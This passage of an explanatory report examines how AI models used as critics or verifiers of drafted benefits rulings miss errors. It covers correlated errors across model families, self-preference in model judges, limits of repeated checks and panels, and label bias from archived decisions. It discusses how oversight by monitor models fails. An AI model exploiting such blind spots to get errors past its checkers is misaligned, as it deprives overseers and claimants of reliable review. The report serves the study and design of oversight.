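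More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for developer and, where they had the data, for architecture and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Raw agreement is misleading for good models, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

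(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities rose.

Some of the trend may be an artefact of faulty answer keys. An accurate model makes few real errors, so a larger share of its recorded errors are correct answers marked wrong, and other accurate models will be marked wrong on the same questions. Faulty keys would not explain the results when Goel and colleagues used models as judges, because the nine judges marked free-text answers without a key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from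 Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Critics that resemble the generator therefore show a weaker form of the self-preference that makes self-critique unreliable.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On one harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. With 10% error rates, a checker from another family would miss 514 of the agency's wrong rulings at a correlation of 0.46 and 442 at 0.38. The correlations come from examination questions, so they are only a rough guide to disability files, but they are a more realistic starting point than assuming zero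 correlation.

### Accuracy or difference

The rows for 0.36 and 0.26 in the agency's table come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested whether a critic from another model family shares fewer errors with the model it checks. They gave 15 open models from five families true and false claims from five datasets. They read each model's verdict both from its text answer and with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect from the model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

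With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The comparison was slightly unfair to cross-family pairs because two families had only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Excluding them made little difference, as false agreement still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe and stayed at 8.4% with the second. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models shared a developer.

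This result may understate how much the agency would gain from a critic that differs from the original model. The probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of claims, and at that rate chance overlap accounts for about half of the joint errors. At the agency's 10% error rate, it accounts for 100 of the 424 joint errors, so reducing the correlation removes a larger share. The models also judged fixed claims without reasoning first, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing.

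In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had OpenAI models judge small Qwen models' solutions to mathematics problems without seeing the right answers. On hard problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of one Qwen model's wrong solutions, while two stronger verifiers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, accepted between 5% and 9%. The generator and verifier came from different developers in every pair, yet the false acceptance rate still varied at least fourfold with the verifier's strength. GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct solutions, since it rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong.

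A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it does make seem to be harder to spot. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier on easier problems, false acceptance rose from 12% for the smallest Qwen model to 55% for one with 28 times as many parameters. If the agency upgrades its drafting model and keeps its old critic, it can't assume the critic will still catch the same share of errors.

Song tried to directly measure the value of using a different model as a reviewer, with the same planted errors as in the test of fresh contexts. Two reviews by the generator's own model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, and the two models' findings overlapped less than those of repeated reviews by one model. The gain could have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models, because the mixed pair did not do significantly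 better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The experiment was also small, and many of its records lack the raw model output, so it is weak evidence either way.

Taken together, the evidence favours choosing a critic first for its accuracy on the generator's own errors, and using family as a tie-breaker.

### Repeated checks and panels

If one check misses 40% of errors, running it five times and approving only the drafts that pass every time will catch more of them, but only up to a limit. Han (2026) explains why in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Some wrong drafts are much more likely than others to pass a given verifier. The first check removes the ones that are easy to catch, so those left are harder, and each later check adds less.

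Suppose the critic always passes 200 of the agency's 1,000 wrong rulings, and has a 25% chance of passing each of the other 800 on any one check. The first check then passes 400 in total.

| Number of checks | Wrong rulings left if checks were independent | Wrong rulings actually left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 160 | 250 |
| 3 | 64 | 213 |
| 5 | 10 | 201 |

No number of checks will bring the total below 200. If a share *p* of drafts is right at the start, a share *b* of the errors always passes and the critic raises no false alarms, the share of approved drafts that are right can never exceed

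*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*b*).

For the agency, *p* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, so the ceiling is 97.8%.

False alarms make matters worse because every extra check also rejects some correct drafts. In one of Han's simulated cases, half of the drafts are correct initially, and a single check accepts an average of 67% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones. The share of approved drafts that are correct rises to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then, the wrong drafts that remain pass almost every check, while correct drafts still fail occasionally.

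The agency can test whether repeated checks are independent by running its critic twice on drafts it knows to be wrong. In the example, the critic passes 400 of 1,000 such drafts (40%) the first time, and passes 250 of those 400 (63%) again. If the checks were independent, the second rate would also be 40%. A large gap between the rates is a reason to change the critic or the evidence it sees instead of repeating the check. Han validated the method only on simulated data, and a few repeats cannot distinguish errors that always pass from errors that nearly always do.

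Panels of different models reach a ceiling as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries as much information as

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)·*ρ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. On one dataset the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

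Some of those errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but disagreement among the 100 people about each item explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. The models therefore failed together mostly for reasons other than the items being hard for people.

An agency that wants three or more checkers should also count how often they all fail together, because correlations between pairs don't determine that rate. For example, if three models are each wrong on half of all cases and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of cases or on none. In a larger test by Chen, all 67 models missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted by a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations. That figure is based on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look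 like a failure by every model.

### Looking for shared errors without labels

Measuring a correlation normally requires cases that experts have marked right or wrong, and the agency has few of them. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute that uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and this error can be detected without knowing which claim is false. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a minimum for the rate of false agreement.

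At the agency, one claim could be "the file shows that the claimant can walk 50 metres" and the other "the file does not show that the claimant can walk 50 metres". Each model would judge the two claims in separate conversations. The claims need careful wording, because the guarantee fails if both could be true or both could be false.

The method cannot detect a shared mistake when the models' answers are consistent. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten they also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the mistake. In the other four they reject the true claim, which looks the same as agreement on the right answer. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement in text answers, depending on the dataset. A model that has learned to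 answer such pairs consistently would produce almost no contradictions, however often it was wrong. A high floor is therefore a good reason to reject a pair of models, but a floor near zero is no evidence that their errors are independent.

Confidence can also help locate the errors that both models miss. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both models accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe had come to rejecting them. Of the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. An agency with access to its models' internal activity could send that tenth to an official, but most of the shared errors would still be in the other nine-tenths.

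## Choosing the model that will act as critic

The quickest way to get a separate critic is to prompt an existing model without training it further. The benefits agency would send it the claimant's file, the rules and the draft ruling, and ask for a verdict with reasons. The agency still has to decide which developer's model to use, how capable it must be and whether a small, cheap one will do.

### Verifier gain

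A useful critic improves the set of drafts that gets through. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the improvement as *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. If the generator is right on a share *p* of cases, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of right drafts and a share *f* of wrong ones, the gain is

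*p*·*a* ÷ (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*f*) − *p*.

The rate *f* already accounts for any correlation between errors, since it is the joint failure rate divided by the generator's error rate. The agency's generator is right 90% of the time, so no verifier can raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

| Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Wrong rulings that pass | False alarms | Accepted drafts that are right | Verifier gain |
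|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 710 | 450 | 92.3% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 20% | 200 | 900 | 97.6% | 7.6 points |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 8,100 | 98.9% | 8.9 points |

The 71% rate comes from Jin and colleagues, whose models accepted that share of their own wrong answers about medical images. The other rates are illustrative. The verifiers in the top two rows are almost equally accurate (they judge 88.4% and 89.0% of drafts correctly), but one passes more than three times as many wrong rulings as the other.

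Lu and colleagues designed verifier gain for a system that keeps drafting until the verifier accepts something. In their tests of 144 pairs of generator and verifier, the gain predicted the real improvement better with ten attempts per problem than with three. The agency should not keep redrafting in this way, because if the generator misreads a file the same way every time, each new draft gives the verifier another chance to accept the same wrong ruling. An agency that sends rejected drafts to officials can still use verifier gain, but only alongside the number of false alarms, because the strictest verifier in the table has the largest gain and would send officials 8,100 correct rulings.

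Gains measured with different generators are not comparable either. If the generator were right only half the time, the verifier in the middle row would produce a gain of 31.8 points instead of 7.6, even with the same error rates.

### The same model, a sibling or another family

Lu and colleagues calculated the gain for 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and graduate-level science. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Each verifier saw a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing and gave a verdict. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked other models in its family, and largest when it checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker models did.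 The better models accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

In two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, training to reason at length widened the difference by reducing the gain from self-checking and raising the gain from checking other families' solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained this way already check their work while solving, so a second check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a count of keywords in four model families, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

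The comparison probably overstates the value of using a critic from a different family, because the generators differ in strength as well as in family. One of the strongest models checks a strong generator when it checks itself, but many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker and leave more room for improvement. The study also defines families narrowly. It counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and does the same for versions of one model before and after later training, so some "cross-family" checks paired closely related models.

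*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar weakness. It tested how well 11 models could find the faulty steps in reasoning by six generators, all of which also served as critics. Four of those six judged their own reasoning less well than that of other models, and the deficit was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open critics. Only Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B judged their own reasoning better. The strongest models may have done worse on their own work partly because a strong model's faults are harder for any critic to find.

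Jin and colleagues adjusted for this difference and still found that models favour their own errors. So a different model of similar ability will probably catch more of the generator's mistakes than the generator would. The evidence is weaker for choosing a critic from another family over a sibling, meaning a model from the same family as the generator. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models within and across families and found little difference in how often both models accepted a false claim. This finding matters for critics that developers train from the generator's base model, since those are siblings too.

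*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares critics while keeping the generator, DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed. On all seven benchmarks, agreement among several models from other families was a better indicator of correct answers than DeepSeek's own verdicts. But this compares a panel with a single checker, so some of the advantage may come from having more opinions.

### Errors by stronger generators are harder to catch

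In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and everyday-language reasoning. To compare generators fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, which may explain part of the drop, but nearly every verifier caught a smaller share of errors when the generator was stronger.

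Weaker models' mistakes seem to be easier to see. Zhou and colleagues used another model to search wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these errors as the generators became stronger. A strong model is more likely to overlook something early and then reason consistently from there. At the agency, this could be a ruling that overlooks one medical report but applies every rule correctly to the rest of the evidence.

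False alarms depended more on the difficulty of the problem. Verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the draft, so on hard problems they sometimes reject a correct answer because their own is wrong. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39% of its false alarms on such problems.

A more capable verifier usually gave better verdicts, but the benefit varied with the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, verdict quality closely tracked the verifier's own ability to solve them. On hard problems, it levelled off. On easy ones, verifiers that could solve nearly everything still differed by about 10 percentage points in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. An agency whose generator is right 90% of the time probably has mostly easy cases, so a model's public leaderboard score will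 not show how good a critic it is. Replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o also added little when the generator was strong, because neither verifier caught many of the generator's errors.

Results from newer models show how badly a weak verifier can perform. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier challenges a generator's answer over one or more rounds, and the procedure then marks some answers as high-confidence. The results below are for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. The last column applies the definition of verifier gain to the marked answers.

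| Generator | Verifier | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on high-confidence answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 15.2% | −4.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 41.4% | 1.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 59.0% | 13.4 points |

Haiku, the weakest verifier, made the selection worse than no selection. It challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate, which were more often wrong. Gemini's larger gain has several possible causes, because it differs from the other two verifiers in strength and family and checked a different generator. A second test kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator and replaced the verifier, the smaller Gemini model Flash-Lite, with GPT-5.5-pro. The difference in accuracy between marked and unmarked answers grew from 6.6 to 17.3 points, but the average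 exchange also grew from 1.9 to 14.3 rounds, so the better check needed far more computation.

### Adding a second model to self-critique

Many organisations will keep self-critique and ask what to add to it. Song tested this by planting errors in texts and collecting 900 reviews from the generator's own model, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One review by the generator's model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the generator's model found 42.7%. But on the texts where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% and the mixed pair found 57%, so much of the advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability.

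Song ran each kind of review three times, and the main figures are the most favourable ones for each arrangement. Depending on the runs chosen, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and the same-model pair found 30.0% to 42.7%.

The advantage of the mixed pair is less certain because the raw output from the same-model reviews is missing, so nobody can now verify them, and because the test had other weaknesses. The matching program compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English, so they may have lost credit. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer key, but it may have had access to it.

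The smaller comparisons are only suggestive, but they indicate that a model from a different developer is not always a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, had an F1 score of 24.0%, while the generator's own model scored 28.6% in a new session. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the generator's model on code (37.2% against 40.7%) but much higher on written tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). The tutorial result is more relevant to the agency because a benefits ruling is more like a tutorial than a program. Adding a third model raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

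About 9% of the false alarms raised by reviewers from other developers came from gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer flagged a real tool or feature as non-existent. Similarly, a critic at the agency that was trained before a change in the law might object to a ruling that follows the new rules, so it needs the current rules in its prompt.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) gives some further evidence that models find different errors. It compares several models as reviewers of research papers with planted errors. Of the errors that at least one of three reviewers found, all three found only about 32%. But in Song's data, two sessions of the same model shared only 52% to 62% of their correct findings, so low overlap between two models is weak evidence that they have different blind spots.

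### How large the critic needs to be

Results on critic size appear to conflict. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, trained a generator to imitate the written reasoning of a model family, and a critic to tell the imitations from the originals. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps. It scored well on unseen pairs, but its verdicts gave the generator nothing useful to learn from. Wang therefore made the critic at least as large as the generator. The paper reports this in a brief remark, without figures.

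By contrast, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found that the critic's size mattered little. One model wrote a draft, a second criticised it and a third rewrote it, and they varied the size of one model at a time. With Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, changing the critic's size moved the success rate on a meeting-planning task by up to 9 percentage points, while changing the size of the model that rewrote the plan moved it by 32. On a task that involved making programs faster, the ranges were 4 and 50 points. Even the smallest critic was better than none, by about 5 to 11 points on the four tasks with percentage scores.

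Wang's critic judged whether reasoning was authentic, not whether it was correct, and the generator trained against its verdicts, so any superficial clue the critic relied on would distort the generator's training. Yang and colleagues' critics had no special training and gave advice to another model, which could reject bad suggestions and find further problems itself. Neither experiment measured how many wrong drafts a critic accepts, which the agency needs to know.

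When Yang and colleagues looked at the critiques themselves, they saw that the larger critic generally found more errors. In one meeting plan with two mistakes, both critics noticed that a meeting was 15 minutes too short, but only the larger one noticed that another fell outside the person's available hours. The rewriting model did not always make use of the errors the larger critic found. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a similar case in which a 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of a story, and the smaller model that rewrote it adopted only isolated parts. An official at the agency could act on the fuller critique, so a result that depends on a model's ability to rewrite may understate how useful a larger critic would be to her.

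Size is a rough guide to how well a model judges answers within a model family, and a poor guide across families. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested how well models' verdicts on their own answers separated right from wrong. On a set of science questions, AUROC rose from about 0.77 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.89 for one with 7 billion, but a DeepSeek model similar in size to the larger Qwen was not a strong self-verifier. There are exceptions within families too. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B was a better critic than the 7-billion-parameter version.

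*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts on critiques, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly. That agreement rate is not a good reason to let a weak model approve rulings, because agreement can be high even if a critic gives nearly the same verdict every time.

### A rule of choice

The agency should choose the affordable model that catches the most errors in its generator's drafts without raising more false alarms than officials can handle. If two candidates are close, it should choose the one from a different model family than the generator. A sensible shortlist contains two or three models at least as capable as the generator, from more than one developer, plus the generator in a fresh context as a baseline. If the agency plans to keep self-critique, it should compare candidates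 only on the errors that self-critique misses.

The test drafts must come from the generator that the critic will check. Han points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make, so planted errors and other models' mistakes are poor substitutes. The agency also needs to know how often each candidate accepts bad drafts and how often it rejects good ones. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of bad plans, while Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the good ones, so a correction that helps one would make the other worse.

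Close results will be common because wrong drafts are scarce. At a 10% error rate, assessors would have to mark about 2,000 drafts to find 200 wrong ones, and a measured catch rate of 50% would still have a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. A preference for a critic from another model family is most useful when results are close, though it guarantees nothing. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.43 between different labs' models on 41 questions, which fell to 0.21 under a provisional re-marking.

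The rule works only if the agency may send claimants' files to more than one developer. If privacy law or a contract forbids this, the same model can still be a useful checker when it has something the generator lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists competing drafts that expose a disagreement, a narrow claim to test, a fresh look at the source, and a checklist built from past failures. MirageCheck already combines the first three.

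The choice of model also matters less where checking takes the same knowledge as answering. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but a model that does not know how a rare disease progresses cannot check a claim about it. A stronger critic should help most in catching contradictory dates and misapplied eligibility rules. For claims about the rare disease, the agency would do better to give the critic a specialist's report or send the case to a doctor.

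## Using past decisions and their written reasons as training data

If no existing model is a good enough critic, an organisation may train one on its own archive. Suppose the benefits agency has 60,000 past decisions by its officials, collected over six years, most with written reasons. The files contain much information that a general model lacks, such as the evidence that usually comes with each condition and the agency's reading of vague rules. But a critic has to learn which decisions were right, and the files seldom record that.

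### What each kind of label measures

The agency has several possible sources of labels.

| Label | What it measures | Coverage | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded decision | What an official decided | Every file | None | Includes the agency's own mistakes |
| Reversal on appeal | Whether a tribunal disagreed, sometimes because of new evidence | Only decisions that claimants challenge | Months | Depends on who appeals |
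| Later outcome | What happened to the claimant, such as a return to work | Only claimants the agency can trace | Often years | The decision itself affects the outcome |
| Blind re-decision | Whether a second expert, who has not seen the first decision, agrees with it | As many files as the agency pays for | Days or weeks | Experts disagree, and may share mistakes |
| Rationale | The reasons an official gave | Most files | None | Often brief, and may justify a decision already made |

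Later outcomes are the hardest to interpret. A claimant who returns to work after being refused may have been fit to work all along, or may have had no other way to pay the rent.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, advises those who publish health data to document who chose each label and how they produced it. They should also flag labels that depend on individual discretion or stand in for something else. Every label in the table fits one of those descriptions. The agency should therefore store the source of each label instead of merging the labels into one column of "right" and "wrong".

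### A critic that predicts the institution

Recorded decisions are the most tempting labels because every file has one. A critic trained on them learns what the agency's officials would probably decide, which helps it catch some mistakes but not others.

Suppose the archive contains 1,000 claims from people who cannot walk. All of them qualify, but officials refused 50 by oversight. A critic trained on these decisions learns to predict an award in such cases, so it will flag a new draft that wrongly refuses one. Suppose the archive also contains 1,000 claims from people with fluctuating pain. They all qualify too, but officials refused 700 because they relied on how the claimant seemed on the day of the assessment. The critic learns to predict a refusal in these cases, so it will approve new drafts that repeat the mistake and flag drafts that avoid it.

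Testing the critic against the archive would not reveal the problem. Its predictions match 95% of the decisions about people who cannot walk and 70% of those about people with fluctuating pain, but its true accuracy is 100% for the first group and zero for the second. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes a similar distinction between random label noise and *label bias*, which includes systematic underdiagnosis. With random noise, a model needs more training data and its measured accuracy is lower than its true accuracy. Label bias remains however much data is added, if all of the data has the same bias.

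The closest legal example is a verifier that Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, trained on Hong Kong judgments from 1900 to 2023. They collected 185,495 cases and kept 58,130. The verifier scores each step in a model's reasoning about a case, and its training labels combine three measures:

- whether the step fits the facts and the law, as judged by GPT-4 with the court's reasoning and judgment in view;
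- whether the step makes progress towards the final judgment, also judged by GPT-4;
- how often the model reaches the court's actual decision when it continues from that step several times.

The lowest of the three becomes the label, so if the court was wrong, a sound step that leads away from its decision will get a low score. Shi and colleagues also left out the two highest appeal courts because their case descriptions were often abbreviated and incomplete. That removed many of the rulings that would have exposed mistakes by the lower courts.

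The complete system agreed with the courts in 80.3% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the same base model trained only to predict judgments. The verifier may account for only part of this gain, because the system also had a generator trained on the courts' reasoning and a set of correction procedures designed by legal experts. The case files were also tidier than real ones. GPT-4 could see the judgment when it added to the descriptions of the facts, although GPT-4 and legal experts then checked that the descriptions did not reveal the result.

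A critic that predicts an agency's decisions can still be useful, because it can flag a draft that departs from the agency's usual practice. An official can then decide whether the departure is justified. The agency should present such a warning as a sign of inconsistency, not as evidence of error.

### Selective labels

Appeals provide an independent opinion, but only on some decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail to illustrate the general problem. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, and they are not a random group, because judges detained them for reasons that may not appear in the data. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had the same problem when they compared an algorithm's predictions with judges' bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine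 Predictions*. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which observes repayment only on the loans it makes, and an employer, which observes performance only among the people it hires.

D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system still come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

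The benefits agency gets its labels from refusals that claimants appeal. In this invented breakdown of its archive, officials refused 24,000 claims, and claimants appealed 6,000 of those refusals.

| What happened | Decisions | Evidence about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Official granted the claim | 36,000 | None |
| Official refused, claimant did not appeal | 18,000 | None |
| Claimant appealed, but the appeal ended without a ruling | 3,300 | None |
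| Tribunal upheld the refusal | 900 | Probably right |
| Tribunal reversed the refusal | 1,800 | Probably wrong |

The archive therefore contains 1,800 refusals labelled as wrong and no grants labelled as wrong. Even if the tribunal is always right, the true number of wrong refusals could be from 1,800 to 23,100, and the number of wrong grants from zero to 36,000.

If the agency trains a critic by marking the 1,800 reversed decisions as wrong and all others as right, every grant in the training data counts as correct. The critic then learns to approve any draft that grants a claim. It also learns to approve wrong refusals, because thousands of them were never appealed and are therefore marked as right.

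A case that was never decided on its merits is easy to mislabel as a finding against the applicant. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports that a 2019 dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases labelled 5,263 cases as having no violation, but only 1,143 of those labels were correct. In most of the others, the court had found the application inadmissible and never decided whether a violation had occurred. The agency would make the same mistake if it treated all 4,200 unsuccessful appeals as proof that the refusals were right, since 3,300 of them ended without a ruling.

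The labelled refusals are also unrepresentative. Researchers study a related problem called *positive and unlabeled learning*, in which some true cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of a sick person who sees a doctor, and so gets a diagnosis, only if the symptoms are bad enough and the person can afford the visit. The chance that a true case gets a label is called its *propensity score*.

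For the agency, the propensity score is the chance that a wrong refusal is reversed. Suppose the agency refused 12,000 claimants who had an adviser and 12,000 who did not, and 2,000 refusals in each group were wrong. If the propensity score is 75% with an adviser and 15% without, the archive shows 1,500 reversals in the first group and 300 in the second. A critic trained on those labels will learn that advised claimants are five times as likely to be wrongly refused, when the true rates are equal. It would then be less likely to object to wrong refusals of claimants without an adviser, who are the least able to appeal.

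### Re-deciding a random sample

The most reliable remedy is to create the missing labels by having experts re-decide random samples of the agency's refusals and grants without seeing the original decisions. Suppose they find 100 errors in 600 refusals and 50 in 900 grants. Scaled up to the whole archive, those rates give about 4,000 wrong refusals and 2,000 wrong grants, or 10% of all decisions. Of the estimated 2,000 wrong grants, the agency has labels only for the 50 the experts found.

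The sample also helps correct the appeal data. If half of the 100 wrong refusals went to claimants with advisers, about 38 of those 50 should already have ended in a reversal, compared with about 8 of the 50 without advisers. The agency could then give each reversal for an unadvised claimant roughly five times as much weight in training. Weighting cannot correct for wrong grants, because the appeal data contain none.

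A second expert's disagreement is only weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose the original official and the second expert are each wrong on 10% of cases, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18% of cases, and the second expert will be wrong in half of those. If a third expert with the same error rate also rejects the original decision, the chance that it was wrong rises from 50% to 90%. This figure will be lower if the experts' errors are correlated. Since psychiatrists often disagree about the same claimant's capacity for work, the agency should record how the experts split rather than label every decision right or wrong.

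Some alternatives take fewer resources but depend on stronger assumptions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-makers saw. They propose filling in some of the missing labels where experts decide consistently. If all officials would refuse a certain kind of claim, the agency would treat refusal as the right answer. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a method that combines experts' decisions with observed outcomes. In simulations, it did better than the alternatives except in one known failure mode. Relying on consistency is risky for the agency because its officials were fairly consistent but wrong about fluctuating pain.

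*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses the differences between decision-makers. A case that goes unlabelled under one might have received a label under another. At the agency, strict officials refuse borderline claims that lenient officials grant, and some of those refusals reach the tribunal. If the tribunal upholds many of these refusals, the lenient officials have probably granted similar claims wrongly. This method works best if the agency assigns claims to officials at random, and the agency still learns little about claims that every official grants.

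Having experts re-decide a random sample of 1,500 files costs much more than either method, but it can reveal a mistake that all officials make, provided the experts do not make it too. The sample won't yield many wrong decisions to train on, so the agency may have to find more by re-deciding the kinds of files that had the most mistakes in the sample, or create them by planting errors in correct decisions.

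### What written reasons add

A good rationale can teach a critic where the fault in a decision lies and why it matters, rather than just that the decision was wrong, which is all a label records. The most useful rationales probably come from appeals, because a tribunal explains its view of someone else's decision. *PILOT-Bench* (2026), a dataset of decisions by the US patent appeal board, separates each decision into the appellant's arguments, the patent examiner's findings, the facts and the board's opinion. A developer could use the examiner's findings as the draft and the board's opinion as the critique. The agency could arrange its 2,700 tribunal rulings in the same way.

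Officials' own reasons are more plentiful but often too short to learn from. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* They trained a model to find weaknesses in specifications, using about 190,000 approved *change requests* from the 3GPP, the body that sets standards for mobile networks. Each request contains the original wording, the revised wording, and an expert's reasons for the change.

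Most of the experts' reasons were brief and showed no working. In one experiment, training directly on these reasons made models worse at explaining which weakness a revision fixed. Dong and colleagues therefore gave larger models the problem and the expert's answer, and asked for a fuller explanation that led to the same answer. They generated several explanations for each request and trained on those instead.

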